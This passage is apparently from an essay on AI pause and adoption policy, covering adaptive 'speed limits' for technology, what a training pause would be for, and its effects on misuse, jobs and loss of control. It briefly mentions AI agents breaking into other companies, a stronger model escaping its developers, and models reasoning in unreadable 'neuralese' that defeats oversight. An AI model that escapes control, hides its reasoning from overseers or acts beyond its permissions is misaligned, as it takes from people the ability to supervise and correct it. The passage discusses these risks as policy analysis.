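Adopting a tool can be worthwhile even when it is expected to cause a net loss at first. If the chance of harm is 40% and users can stop using the tool, full adoption loses an expected $0.2 billion in the first year. But it also shows whether the tool is safe, and that knowledge is worth $0.54 billion in the second year, so adoption is still the better choice.

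Preparation can also make it reasonable to use a technology that would otherwise be too dangerous. If backup plans cut the possible damage from $3 billion to $2 billion, full adoption in the first year is best in all four cases in the table.

The assumption that use reveals harm quickly is optimistic. In Business & Finance, Gans mentions leaded gasoline and Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. People used both for decades before governments banned them. During a training pause, widespread use would reveal harms that appear within months and leave traces, but a two-year pause would be too short to show what AI does to children over their whole schooling. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of where people may be unable to remove AI after discovering that it harms learning.

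### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides how far to develop or deploy a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can't reverse an expansion. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to expand because it gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does.

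They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand in each period and changes with the evidence. A government might let ten hospitals use AI for diagnosis in the first year and a hundred in the second if all goes well, or allow no further expansion if it doesn't. The regulator sets each period's limit at the amount of expansion it would choose using only its own information.

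They prove that no other rule gives a better result in the worst case, whatever else the firm may know. If a firm that is too eager to expand stops below the limit, it probably has a reason that society would share. A limit lets it stop, whereas a fixed schedule that required expansion would not. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covers only learning by use and reaches a similar conclusion for limits that change with the regulator's beliefs.

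Among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. With a fixed two-year pause, the government would want to end it early if six months of evidence showed that the next model was safe, and to extend it if the evidence was alarming.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't specify how fast AI should develop, where the limit should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it. They also use a single variable for the scale of technology, while a training pause stops development and leaves adoption unlimited. Their reasoning supports limiting AI's connections to hospitals if those cause the main harm, and limiting training if stronger models do.

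They think the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. Their paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. That incident did little economic damage, but hindsight is also a poor way to judge a precaution, because skipping it may have been a mistake even if no harm followed.

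### What the extra time is for

Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, objected in July 2026 that advocates of a pause do not say what the extra time is for. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* had already made a related objection to a simple six-month pause. It accepts that more time would help, but points out that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on and that preparing society requires a plan.

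*What happens after we stop AI?* suggests using the time for social reforms but argues that a pause shouldn't wait for a plan, because "The house is on fire!" A reader of the post replies that stopping without a plan is bad policy when people have already deployed so much AI and invested so much in it. The reader would rather decide what AI should do and stop the rest.

Comparing a training pause to leaving a burning house works only if almost all the danger comes from building stronger models. People who leave the house get away from the fire, but during a pause they would keep using existing AI and chips would keep accumulating, so they would need a plan for both.

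More specifically, a pause could lower risk by making room for safety research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that in some realistic scenarios, humanity will die or lose power unless alignment researchers get more time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and another minimum share for serving customers. In its example, according to Gan, the shares are 25% and 70%, which leaves 5% for capability research. Some of the safety work, such as better monitoring of models in use, needs a lot of computing power.

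Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They give a condition for ending a halt rather than a list of projects. They want development to resume only when researchers have justified confidence that it won't cause a catastrophe, and they think this could take decades.

Achiam's objection is therefore unfair to the most detailed proposals but a good challenge to anyone who asks for a pause of a set length. For example, a two-year pause could give a hospital ample time to replace its computers, which might take 18 months, but be almost useless for alignment, which might take 30 years.

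### Misuse, accidents, jobs and loss of control

Adaptation is most promising against accidents, because people can see many of them, trace the cause and change their procedures. This is easier when the model stays the same.

Using existing models during a pause can also reduce misuse, though some kinds more than others. Companies can repair software once they find a flaw, but they can't repair the human body in the same way. Barnett and Scher doubt that defenses can keep up with biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against. Toner is more hopeful about preparation but warns that it could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. A pause would help space out those threats.

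Job losses are different because adoption causes them, and a training pause doesn't stop adoption. If firms replace 300,000 workers a year with existing AI and a country can retrain 200,000, the number waiting for retraining grows by 100,000 a year even during a pause. The pause prevents a stronger model from displacing more workers, but the government still has to expand retraining or support people who can't find work.

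Adaptation may help very little against loss of control. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because people have long experience of powerful tools ending up in the wrong hands, but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Ordinary use of existing models, such as writing a million good discharge letters, is also weak evidence about what a stronger model would do if it had a chance to escape its developers. The stronger model could get that chance inside an AI company before any hospital had used it.

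Safety research addresses the danger more directly, but its lessons may not carry over to stronger models. People who learned to supervise AI by reading its reasoning would have to start again with a model that reasoned in neuralese rather than readable text. Gan estimates the effect in the scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A one-year pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts that chance to about 15% if everything researchers learn stays useful, and to about 31% if half of it loses its value by the time the final model arrives.

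If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive by the end of the 18-month takeoff period, the best time to start the pause moves from the first day to about nine months in. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause starts on the first day. Like Gan's other figures, these percentages are based on guesses.

Existing models could do some of that safety research themselves. Anthropic already has tens of thousands of AI agents working on research and engineering, and during a pause it could assign many more of them to safety. This might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but AI companies would have to redirect computing power to it. It would not require hospitals or banks to use AI more than they do today.
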